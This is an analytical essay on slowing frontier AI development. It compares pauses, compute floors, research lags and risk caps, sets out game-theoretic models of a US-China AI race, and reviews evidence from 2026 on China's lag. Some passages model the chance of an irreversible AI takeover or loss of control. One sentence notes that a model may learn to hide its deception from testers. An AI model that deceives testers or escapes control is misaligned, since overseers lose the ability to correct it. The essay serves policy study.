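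The model also has only one company, so no rival can move ahead while it waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how anyone would enforce it.

### Four ways to pace AI companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group published in August 2026, contains more specific proposals. It describes four options:

1. A pause, during which companies stop improving their best models. The government could enforce it by making them use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
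2. Compute floors, which are minimum shares of computing power for particular purposes. For example, companies might have to use 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% to make their models more capable.
3. A lag on the models used for AI research, so that companies can use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A risk cap, under which outside assessors estimate the danger from each company and the government keeps it below a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

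The group suggests starting with a pause because it needs little preparation, then moving to floors or a lag, and eventually to a risk cap. It thinks a well-run risk cap would be best because companies could comply by using safer designs or withdrawing a model that misbehaves, as well as by slowing down.

The 1% figure comes from an example in which the group imagines that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating programming to outperforming top human experts at almost every mental task. It supposes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during this period, which a risk cap could reduce to about 40%. Divided among three companies, this is roughly 1% per company per month. The group admits that this is enormously high. American aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

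### Testing a risk cap against a deadline

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used this example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) to test whether a government could limit both danger and delay. Gan supposes that the government caps the monthly danger and promises that no advance in AI will arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped.

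Gan measures danger with a monthly hazard rate. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H),

where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. It is slightly below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

The hazard, H, has two sources. State hazard comes from operating a model and grows for as long as the model is in use. Step hazard comes from developing a stronger model and depends on the size of the advance, not on how long it takes. Suppose operating the models adds 0.01 a month and an advance adds 0.05. H is then 0.15 if the advance takes ten months and 0.25 if it takes twenty. Going slowly therefore increases the hazard unless people use the time to make AI safer.

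In Gan's model, safety research lowers the hazard of all later models. Companies normally spend 5% of their computing power on it, and each month of research at that level removes 8.3% of the later hazard. With these assumptions, he works out how much research the risk cap requires:

- Without any safety research, the most capable model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month.
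- Gan's cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Safety research must therefore cut the hazard by a factor of 57, which takes almost six halvings.
- If a company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task would take 17.2 months.
- The government has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay.

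The company also has to develop the new models during those 30 months, and safety research may be less productive than Gan assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, even a company that did only safety research would need more than 30 months, so no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

Gan finds a plan that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. The company uses all its computing power for safety research for the first year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it has four times as much after a year. Development that would have taken half its computing power now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety research.

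At exactly 69% productivity, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in Gan's main full-speed case. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. That loss is fairly small only because services are worth much more in the later years. Customers get no services at all for the first 30 months, which few companies could survive without government support. If a government could rule out any productivity below Gan's original assumption, a plan with only 7.5 months of full-time safety research would reduce customers' five-year loss to 4.1%. At Gan's assumed productivity, that plan would also leave an 8% risk.

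The 8% covers only the period before AI reaches the level of top experts. Gan assumes that the danger then ends, for instance because an AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper with a similar model, makes the same assumption. If the danger continues, the total risk is higher than 8%.

Gan also examines whether to wait for more advanced models before pausing for safety research. In his main case, a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning, when it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. This holds even if better models make safety research three times as productive. Waiting has a substantial advantage only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn early on becomes useless for later models. The best time to pause is then after about nine months, which leaves a 27% risk instead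 of 30%. Waiting too long is dangerous because, at full speed, three-quarters of the hazard comes in the last three of the 18 months.

### The missing measurements

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan chose the 8.3% figure so that a one-year pause in his model would lower the risk from 75% to the AI Futures Project's 40%. His results therefore follow from the group's guesses and are not evidence that those guesses are right.

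The amount of safety work needed also depends heavily on the starting risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10%, the median estimate among published AI researchers, and the cap stayed the same, the most capable model's hazard would be only about four times the cap. The minimum time for safety research would fall from 17.2 months to about six. Gan reports that lower starting risks do not change the productivity needed, but this is because he lowers the cap in proportion.

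To enforce a risk cap, the government would need to know each company's current hazard. A safe year would be only weak evidence that a company was under the 1% monthly cap, because a company with a hazard of 2% a month would still have about a 79% chance of one.

Assessors would have to rely on judgement, and those with different views of AI could put the same company far above or far below the cap. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several groups of assessors the same access as employees and taking a weighted average of their estimates. The choice of weights could then decide whether a company may operate. The project also warns that companies would press assessors to report low risks, and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, has already published a risk report using information from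 AI companies, but the AI Futures Project notes that it contains no numerical estimates.

Researchers can measure some related things, such as how often a model deceives its testers before and after a month of safety work. But a model that deceives testers 8% less often is not necessarily 8% less likely to cause a catastrophe, and it may even have learned to hide its deception better. Under Gan's plan, the government only has to rule out very low values for the productivity of safety research, but nobody currently has the evidence to do that.

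A monthly cap can also allow a large total risk. Three companies that each had a hazard of 1% a month for 30 months would together have a 59% chance of causing a catastrophe. At Gan's slightly higher cap, the chance would be 77%, higher than his estimate for full speed. The risk under his plan is much lower because the hazard reaches the cap only at the end.

### Rules that need no hazard estimate

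Governments could instead limit things that are easier to check. For example, auditors can see how much computing power a company uses for customers without knowing how likely the company is to cause a catastrophe. Safety research is harder to identify because it often makes models more capable too. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that secretly wanted to improve its models would then have to share the improvements with its competitors. But companies might avoid using their newest methods in safety experiments, which would make the research less useful.

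Another option is to regulate only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that better methods may let companies build dangerous systems with less computing power. It recommends using such thresholds at most to decide which models need closer examination. The think tank IFP proposes thresholds for the automation of AI research itself. If companies exceeded these thresholds, the government would encourage them to move people and computing power from the dangerous research to other work, such as developing new applications.

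In Gan's model, compute floors give the same development schedule however well safety research works, but the risk varies. Under a risk cap, the company has to wait until it is safe enough to continue, so the delay depends on how productive safety research is. If it is half as productive as Gan assumes, the cap delays development by up to 25 months instead of 12. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the delay is up to 52 months, far beyond the deadline.

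Slowing down can also increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a 21-month lag on the models used for research raises it by 16.8 points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. A one-year pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, even if nobody learns anything, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the most dangerous stages more quickly. Gan cautions that such rapid progress could be more dangerous than it is in his model.

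He also compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. The changes in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, were:

| Rule | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 15 lower | 71 lower |
| Early pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 21 lower | 68 lower |
| Lag on models used for research | 12 higher | 36 lower |
| Risk cap | 24 higher | 74 lower |

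The risk cap can achieve the best result, but floors and an early pause are more dependable because they reduced the risk under all ten sets of assumptions. This is a good reason to prefer them if safety research has some effect but nobody knows how much.

The AI Futures Project objects that fixed compute floors cause most of their delay early on, but extra time would be more valuable later, when more capable AI could help with safety research. Gan finds that later delays are better if safety research becomes more productive as AI or computing power improves, or if the danger continues after AI reaches the level of top experts. All of these conditions are plausible, so his comparison does not settle the disagreement.

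Compute floors also require judgements about risk. An auditor can check that a company uses 25% of its computing power for safety without estimating the hazard, but the government still has to decide whether 25% is justified. It can start with a low floor and change it later. The AI Futures Project recommends trying a floor of 5–20% for safety research now, partly so that companies and auditors can learn how to run the system. Its members disagree about whether stricter limits would already be worthwhile, but they are confident that such limits should begin around the time AI fully automates programming. Their median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

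A small trial of this kind would delay the leading companies only slightly. A year-long pause would use up most or all of the lead that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States has, so the case for it also depends on what rivals would do during that year.

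## The argument that racing is unavoidable

A country may accept every argument for caution and still think it too risky to slow down, because a rival might then build the same dangerous technology first and decide how to use it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post that disputes this reasoning, quotes Hunter Ash, who supports it: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

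The argument has four premises:

1. A rival will build extremely capable AI whatever the cautious country does.
2. The first country to build it gains a decisive advantage, which means that it can take control of all the others.
3. A country that slows down forfeits its lead.
4. Losing the race is worse than the extra danger that comes from racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list similar assumptions in *Against racing to AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They add the assumption that AGI is feasible soon, since there is less reason to hurry towards something in the distant future.

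Some people who call the race unavoidable are predicting that countries will race. Others are advising one country that racing is its best choice. A company may also use the word as an excuse, arguing that nobody should blame it for building something that others would have built anyway.

A country that is certain its rival will race may still do better by holding back if a second racer would make a catastrophe much more likely. Racing can also be the right choice for each country separately even though both would gain from a treaty. And a company that says others would race anyway has a weak excuse if its own racing persuaded them to start.

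### One race with different stakes

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 100 units, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either races, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and does D units of harm to each country. If both hold back, both get zero.

If D is 500, a country that races alone can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. If both race, each can expect 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 500 = −5. A country that holds back while its rival races has no chance of the prize but shares the danger, so it can expect −50. The results for this case and three variations are:

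| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Chance of catastrophe if both race | Racing alone | Both racing | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 40 | −5 | −50 |
| 1,000 | 10% | −10 | −55 | −100 |
| 1,000 | 20% | −10 | −160 | −100 |
| 500 | 20% | 40 | −60 | −50 |

With D at 500 and a 10% risk, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing if the other holds back (40 rather than 0) and also if the other races (−5 rather than −50). So both race and get −5, although both would get 0 if they both held back.

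Raising D to 1,000 produces a trust game. Racing alone now yields −10, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. But a country that expects its rival to race should also race, because racing then yields −55 and holding back yields −100. The switch between the two games happens when D is 900.

These two cases assume that a second racer adds no danger. If racing together doubles the risk to 20% and D is 1,000, a country does better to hold back even if the other races. If D is 500, each country wants to race only if the other does not, which game theorists call a game of chicken. A government then has a reason to announce that it will race whatever its rival does, because a rival that believes the announcement should hold back. Claims that the race is unavoidable may therefore be bargaining tactics as well as forecasts.

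In the example, the loser only misses the prize, but under the fourth premise losing is terrible. Suppose the winner's domination harms the loser by 200 units, D is 1,000 and racing together doubles the risk. Against a country that races, holding back now yields −280 and racing yields −240, so racing is better again. But racing against a country that holds back still yields −10, because that country won't win and dominate the racer. So fear of defeat can justify racing only if the rival would race anyway.

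### When restraint can hold

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was one of the first formal models of an AI race. In it, competing teams choose how careful to be, and precautions slow them down. Disaster becomes more likely when the teams are bitter enemies. It can also become more likely when they know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety to give up to overtake. The model assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which makes racing more attractive than it would be to a government that fears extinction more than defeat.

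Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust game. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their own survival. They then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous:

- A system that could defeat a nuclear power threatens that power's survival, so the rival has a reason to attack the project before it is finished.
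- To overcome every army and every other AI system, the winning system would probably have to improve very quickly. Researchers would then have little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- The few people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones, which would probably end liberal democracy.

Katzke and Futerman consider how a country might race without provoking a war. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, so there would be no need to beat it. The country might hide its project, but the rival could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. The rival might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

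This argument gives good reason to think that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. To show that the countries are in a trust game, Katzke and Futerman must also show that a country would do worse by racing alone than under mutual restraint. They think any non-negligible chance of these disasters is enough, but in the example above, a 10% chance of losing 500 units is not. The danger of war may make racing alone the worse option, since a rival could attack even if it had no project of its own. A further 10% chance of losing 500 units in a war would reduce the payoff from racing alone from 40 to below zero. The threat to democracy is a weaker deterrent, because leaders who expect to control the AI may not see it as a loss.

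Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact condition for each game. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from the added danger. A country that develops at the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

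(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

and in a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if c is larger.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, and winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the gain is 20. If c is 10, each country should accelerate, but if c is 30, mutual restraint is stable. The third premise is a matter of degree here, because a country that slows down loses only part of its chance of winning.

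Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which AGI may arrive in any round and AI brings some income in the meantime. If accelerating earns more income, restraint is harder to sustain. In the same example, suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round and a country that accelerates alone earns 2 units more per round than under mutual restraint. If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, restraint is stable only if c is above 38, instead of 20. Countries that can change pace may threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats, but they must be able to detect the cheating.

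In the main version of the game, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, because the danger is the same whether one or both accelerate. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game changes if the danger is greater when both accelerate, as in the 20% cases above.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe can be worse than defeat and one country can start ahead. Each country either races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe, which makes it less likely to win. The paper measures the harm of a catastrophe, C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1 and defeat in a winner-takes-all race is worth 0. If C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as a safe victory is above it.

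They find four kinds of strategic situation, which they call worlds:

| World | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, but the country behind races |
| Preemption | Both race |

For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give Preemption if C is below about 1.6, Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. These figures use the lower of their two settings for technological uncertainty. With the higher setting, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a country's chance of winning.

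Pausing against a racer can make sense in this model because the pausing country may still win. With the lower uncertainty setting, it has an 18% chance of winning, which reduces the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If C is high enough, this reduction outweighs the better chance of winning from racing.

Subversion shows how a country can be right to hold back even if its rival won't. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. The country behind would raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. If C is 2, the country behind should race, but the leader should still pause.

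Whether a government should race therefore depends on how it compares defeat with extinction. If it thinks they are almost equally bad, C is close to zero and the government should race against an equal rival. Katzke and Futerman mention that the physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The 15% risk is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers, so it shares the weaknesses of those surveys.

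### A rival that deploys anyway

In most of these models, restraint is possible if the catastrophe would be bad enough. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once a race is under way.

In his model, the first country to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize V, of which the other country gets a share S. Otherwise both countries lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

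- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- The other country: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both payoffs contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D. When a country subtracts one from the other to see whether it should go first, this loss cancels out.

Suppose the prize is 100, the winner takes all of it, the chance of safety is 90%, deployment costs 10 and D is 1,000. The country that deploys first has an expected payoff of −20, and the other has −100, so each would rather go first. If D is 10,000, the expected payoffs fall to −920 and −1,000, but going first is still better by 80.

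Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which countries rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. With D at 1,000, a country wants to go first if the prize is above about 11, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 122. If D rises to 2,000, the threshold for wanting to go first stays the same but the threshold for a positive expected value rises to 233, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the suicide region.

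The chance of catastrophe does not cancel out completely, because a catastrophe also destroys the prize. If the chance of safety fell to 50%, a country would want to go first only if the prize were above 20. But if a country thinks its rival is less careful, a larger potential catastrophe makes it more eager to race. If it believes its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, then with D at 1,000 the advantage of going first grows by 100 units. Each country may think it is the more careful one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

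Tan's comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither country deploys, because he assumes that the rival will keep accelerating by default. In the earlier example with D at 1,000, that outcome is better than racing alone, which is better than holding back while the rival races. Abraham and colleagues study the choice before the race begins, when each country can still influence the other. Tan's comparison therefore differs from the models that allow restraint mainly in its assumption that the rival will deploy anyway.

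A country is rarely certain about this. In the earlier example, with a 10% risk however many countries race, it should race if the chance that its rival will race is above these levels:

| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Race if the rival's chance of racing is above |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0% (always race) |
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

As Tan finds, if the rival is certain to race, the country should race whatever D is. But if there is any real chance that the rival will hold back, the size of the catastrophe matters. In the table, when D is 1,000, a country should hold back only if it is at least 82% confident that its rival will too.

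These figures assume that one country's choice does not affect the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing makes a rival more likely to race, by convincing the rival that it is in danger and that restraint is hopeless. Suppose D is 1,000 and the rival has a 20% chance of racing. If this chance is fixed, racing is slightly better, with an expected value of −19 against −20 for holding back. But if racing would raise the chance to 90%, its expected value falls to about −50, much worse than holding back. The belief that a race is unavoidable could then cause a race that neither country needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race either way, because they think such certainty is unrealistic.

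Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is much more pessimistic about stopping a rival. He argues that AI is harder to control by agreement than nuclear weapons were, because civilian and military uses are difficult to separate, inspectors cannot easily verify what a country is doing, and economic and military motives both favour speed. He cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons.

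That example does not fit a shared catastrophe well. Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and neither risked its own extinction by building drones. Dasdan also makes it a condition of his framework that racing is the best choice whatever others do, which is not true in the trust-game models. His point about inspections is more important. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, so countries could check whether a rival was keeping its promise. If they are wrong, even countries that both prefer restraint may race because neither can trust the other.

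A country can also try to make racing less attractive to its rival. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they worry that better security would leave missile strikes as the only credible threat. Deterrence would also stop working once developers no longer needed large data centres that others could find and attack.

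### Paying for the danger or sharing the prize

Tan does not expect voluntary pauses to work because they leave each country's incentives unchanged. He proposes changing the payoffs in two ways.

One remedy is to make whoever deploys first pay for the danger to everyone. With D at 1,000 and a 10% risk, the two countries together face an expected loss of 200. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D, or 2,000, would make the first country take that whole loss into account. It would then deploy only for a prize above 233, the same threshold above which the two countries together expect to gain.

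Nobody could collect the money after human extinction, so the developer would have to deposit it in advance. Tan proposes that the developer lose the deposit if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. The deposit could then be much smaller than the amount given by his formula. Under the formula, the developer pays 2,000 only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 10% chance of happening, so a certain loss of 200 would discourage deployment just as much. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but he thinks smaller sums would still help.

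His other proposal is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 48% of it would raise the deployment threshold to the same 233. At 50%, going first would bring no advantage. AI companies or countries could agree to this before anyone knew who would win.

Someone has to enforce these arrangements. A national regulator could hold a company's deposit, but no authority has comparable power over the United States and China. A winner with a decisive advantage could also break its promise to share the prize. Such promises are therefore most credible when the winner cannot dominate the loser, but that is also when the loser has least to fear.

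Inspections might help, but Tan expects their effect to change over time. Early on, a country that sees its rival is far behind has time to make its AI safe. Near the end, a country that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing, so that the losing side has less reason to rush.

Tan also doubts that a smaller AI disaster would frighten countries into slowing down, unless it led them to adopt rules that changed the payoffs. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, such a disaster could make restraint stable without such rules if it raised both countries' estimates of c above the gain from accelerating. Each country would still need to believe that the other had reached the same conclusion.

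### Would the winner dominate?

The case for racing is much weaker if coming second is only a temporary setback. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage. They argue that dominance may depend on the size of the gap between countries' AI capabilities rather than on who reaches a particular level first. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one only slightly behind.

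Some argue that a large lead in AI may be hard to achieve. Catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, partly because a follower can train its model on a better one's answers. A rival government could also steal the leading model. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, while only level five would stop the most capable states. A government that was falling dangerously far behind could sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them. Even very capable AI would not immediately produce large numbers of weapons, since progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

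The best reply is that AI may start to improve itself so quickly that a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. A three-month lead makes the leader's AI about 19% more capable than its rival's if capabilities double every year, but eight times as capable if they double every month. The leader might then use its AI to protect its models and data centres before the rival could respond.

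Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would also make loss of control more likely, so there might be no human winner. This lowers the value of winning, but a follower would still not be safe, since it would also suffer if the leader lost control. And a leader might still keep control and dominate everyone else. They accept that their arguments are not conclusive and lower their estimate of the benefit of racing only modestly.

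Their own figures show how much depends on this. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They reduce the value of mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, which still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. They then reduce the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But racing is still as good as holding back against a restrained rival, and better against a racer. Restraint becomes the better choice against a restrained rival only if cooperation brings some benefit of its own, such as shared safety research, and they argue that it would.

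The argument for racing has a problem whether or not the advantage is decisive. Losing is less disastrous if it isn't, which makes the fourth premise harder to defend. If the advantage is decisive, Katzke and Futerman's argument applies, and a rival that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack first. Theft makes the problem worse, because a leader may lose its lead if it can't keep its models secret and may provoke an attack if it can.

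A country can also try to make losing the race less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its resilience and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. If this worked, the country would have less to fear from coming second and could be more cautious. It would help far less against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

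### The estimates behind inevitability

The claim that competition leaves no choice still depends on the probability of catastrophe, because that probability and the harm a catastrophe would do determine which game, in the game-theory sense, the countries are playing.

Take the earlier example again, with D at 500 and the same risk whether one country races or both do. Below a 9.1% chance of catastrophe, both countries gain from a mutual race, so there is no dilemma. Between 9.1% and 16.7% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 16.7% they are in a trust game. The published medians fall into all three ranges:

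| Chance of catastrophe | Game | Published medians in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9.1% | Both gain by racing | Skeptics (0.1%), superforecasters (0.38%), AI experts in the 2022 tournament (3%) |
| 9.1% to 16.7% | Prisoner's dilemma | Published AI researchers (10%) |
| Above 16.7% | Trust game | The concerned group (25%) |

The comparison is only rough, because the surveys had no question about the chance of catastrophe if countries race. The ranges also depend on the values in the example. If D is 5,000, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only at probabilities between about 1% and 2%. If D is 500 but the loss from losing the race equals the gain from winning it, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at every probability below 16.7%, because neither country then expects to gain if both race.

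In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly extends a series of games to include existential risks that build up over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. So anyone who says that nobody can calculate the harms of AI cannot also be confident that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Even if the rival is certain to race, the harm of catastrophe cancels out only if a second racer adds no danger. A defender of racing would have to assume this to argue that the estimates don't matter. Suppose the rival's racing alone creates a 10% risk. With D at 1,000, joining the race is worthwhile only if it raises the risk to no more than about 14.3%. With D at 10,000, the limit is about 10.4%. Two racing countries may well be more dangerous than one, because each has less time for safety work and more reason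 to cut corners.

A government that relies on this reply therefore has to estimate how likely its rival is to race, how much danger it would add by racing too, and how bad a catastrophe would be. The first is probably the easiest to investigate, because the rival's spending, laws and behaviour when others slow down are evidence of its intentions.

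## Evidence from 2026 on leads, rivals and restraint

In American debates about the AI race, the rival is nearly always China. The case for racing assumes that Chinese companies will build extremely capable AI whatever Americans do, and that the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. Some evidence on both points emerged in 2026, when researchers estimated the size of the lead, the leading American companies stopped parts of their work after safety incidents, and the two governments agreed to hold talks about AI.

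### What each side says

The best-known call for restraint came from the head of Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that somebody independent can check whether the companies keep their promises. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
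2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies, has the same aim. But Amodei also accepts part of the argument for racing. In a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to widen the lead first by tightening controls on chips.

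President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that the United States had to keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). At a summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he also said that it had some bad elements and needed watching (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

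Chinese statements are mixed too. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes an earlier passage in which the same state newspaper described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect an American monopoly. Chinese companies also talk like competitors. When Elon Musk predicted that one of them would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, the head of China's Z.ai answered that it "won't take that long" (Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*).

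The Chinese suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants to slow down with stronger chip controls in place. Such an offer gives China little reason to slow down too, and in a trust game it may even make a race more likely.

### How far behind China is

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an estimate that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow.

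The first figure comes mainly from the research group Epoch, which finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The second builds on a calculation by the think tank IFP:

- The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
- Judging by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that advantage should be worth a lead of about 13 months.
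- Chinese companies win back about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one.

Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, close to the gap that Epoch observed. Distillation on this scale requires many answers. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, reports Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's Claude models in three months.

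ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Companies that follow can also buy older training data cheaply, read about methods that others have tested, and steal secrets. The article therefore puts the total benefit slightly above 6.5 months. It also suggests adding about two months to the American lead, because Epoch dates models by their public release and American companies often wait months to release their best models.

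### What a slowdown would do to the lead

IFP's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much limits on computing power would shorten the American lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, it adds 3.25 months. The table applies this rule to several cuts in the computing power that American companies use to improve their models. It shows two possibilities for each cut because nobody knows how much Chinese companies would gain from copying if the lead shrank.

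| Cut in American computing power | Advantage over China | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half of it | Lead if copying recovers up to 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| By half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| By three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |
| By nine-tenths | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | None |

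ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would lose a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it. The table supports this if inputs are cut by half. Stricter proposals seem likely to lose more of it. The AI Futures Project's example of compute floors leaves companies 5% of their computing power for making models more capable. If companies now use half their computing power for that purpose, this would be a 90% cut.

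American companies might be able to stop completely for a short time without losing their lead. Chinese companies could match the frozen American models in six or seven months by copying them, but would then have nothing better to copy. They would need about 13 months to reach the same level relying on their own computing power. They would probably pull ahead at some point between the two, because they could build on what they had copied. That leaves enough time for a pause of several months, and perhaps for the shorter end of Amodei's "year or two", but not for two years.

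Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned his company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese press account in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to get ahead.

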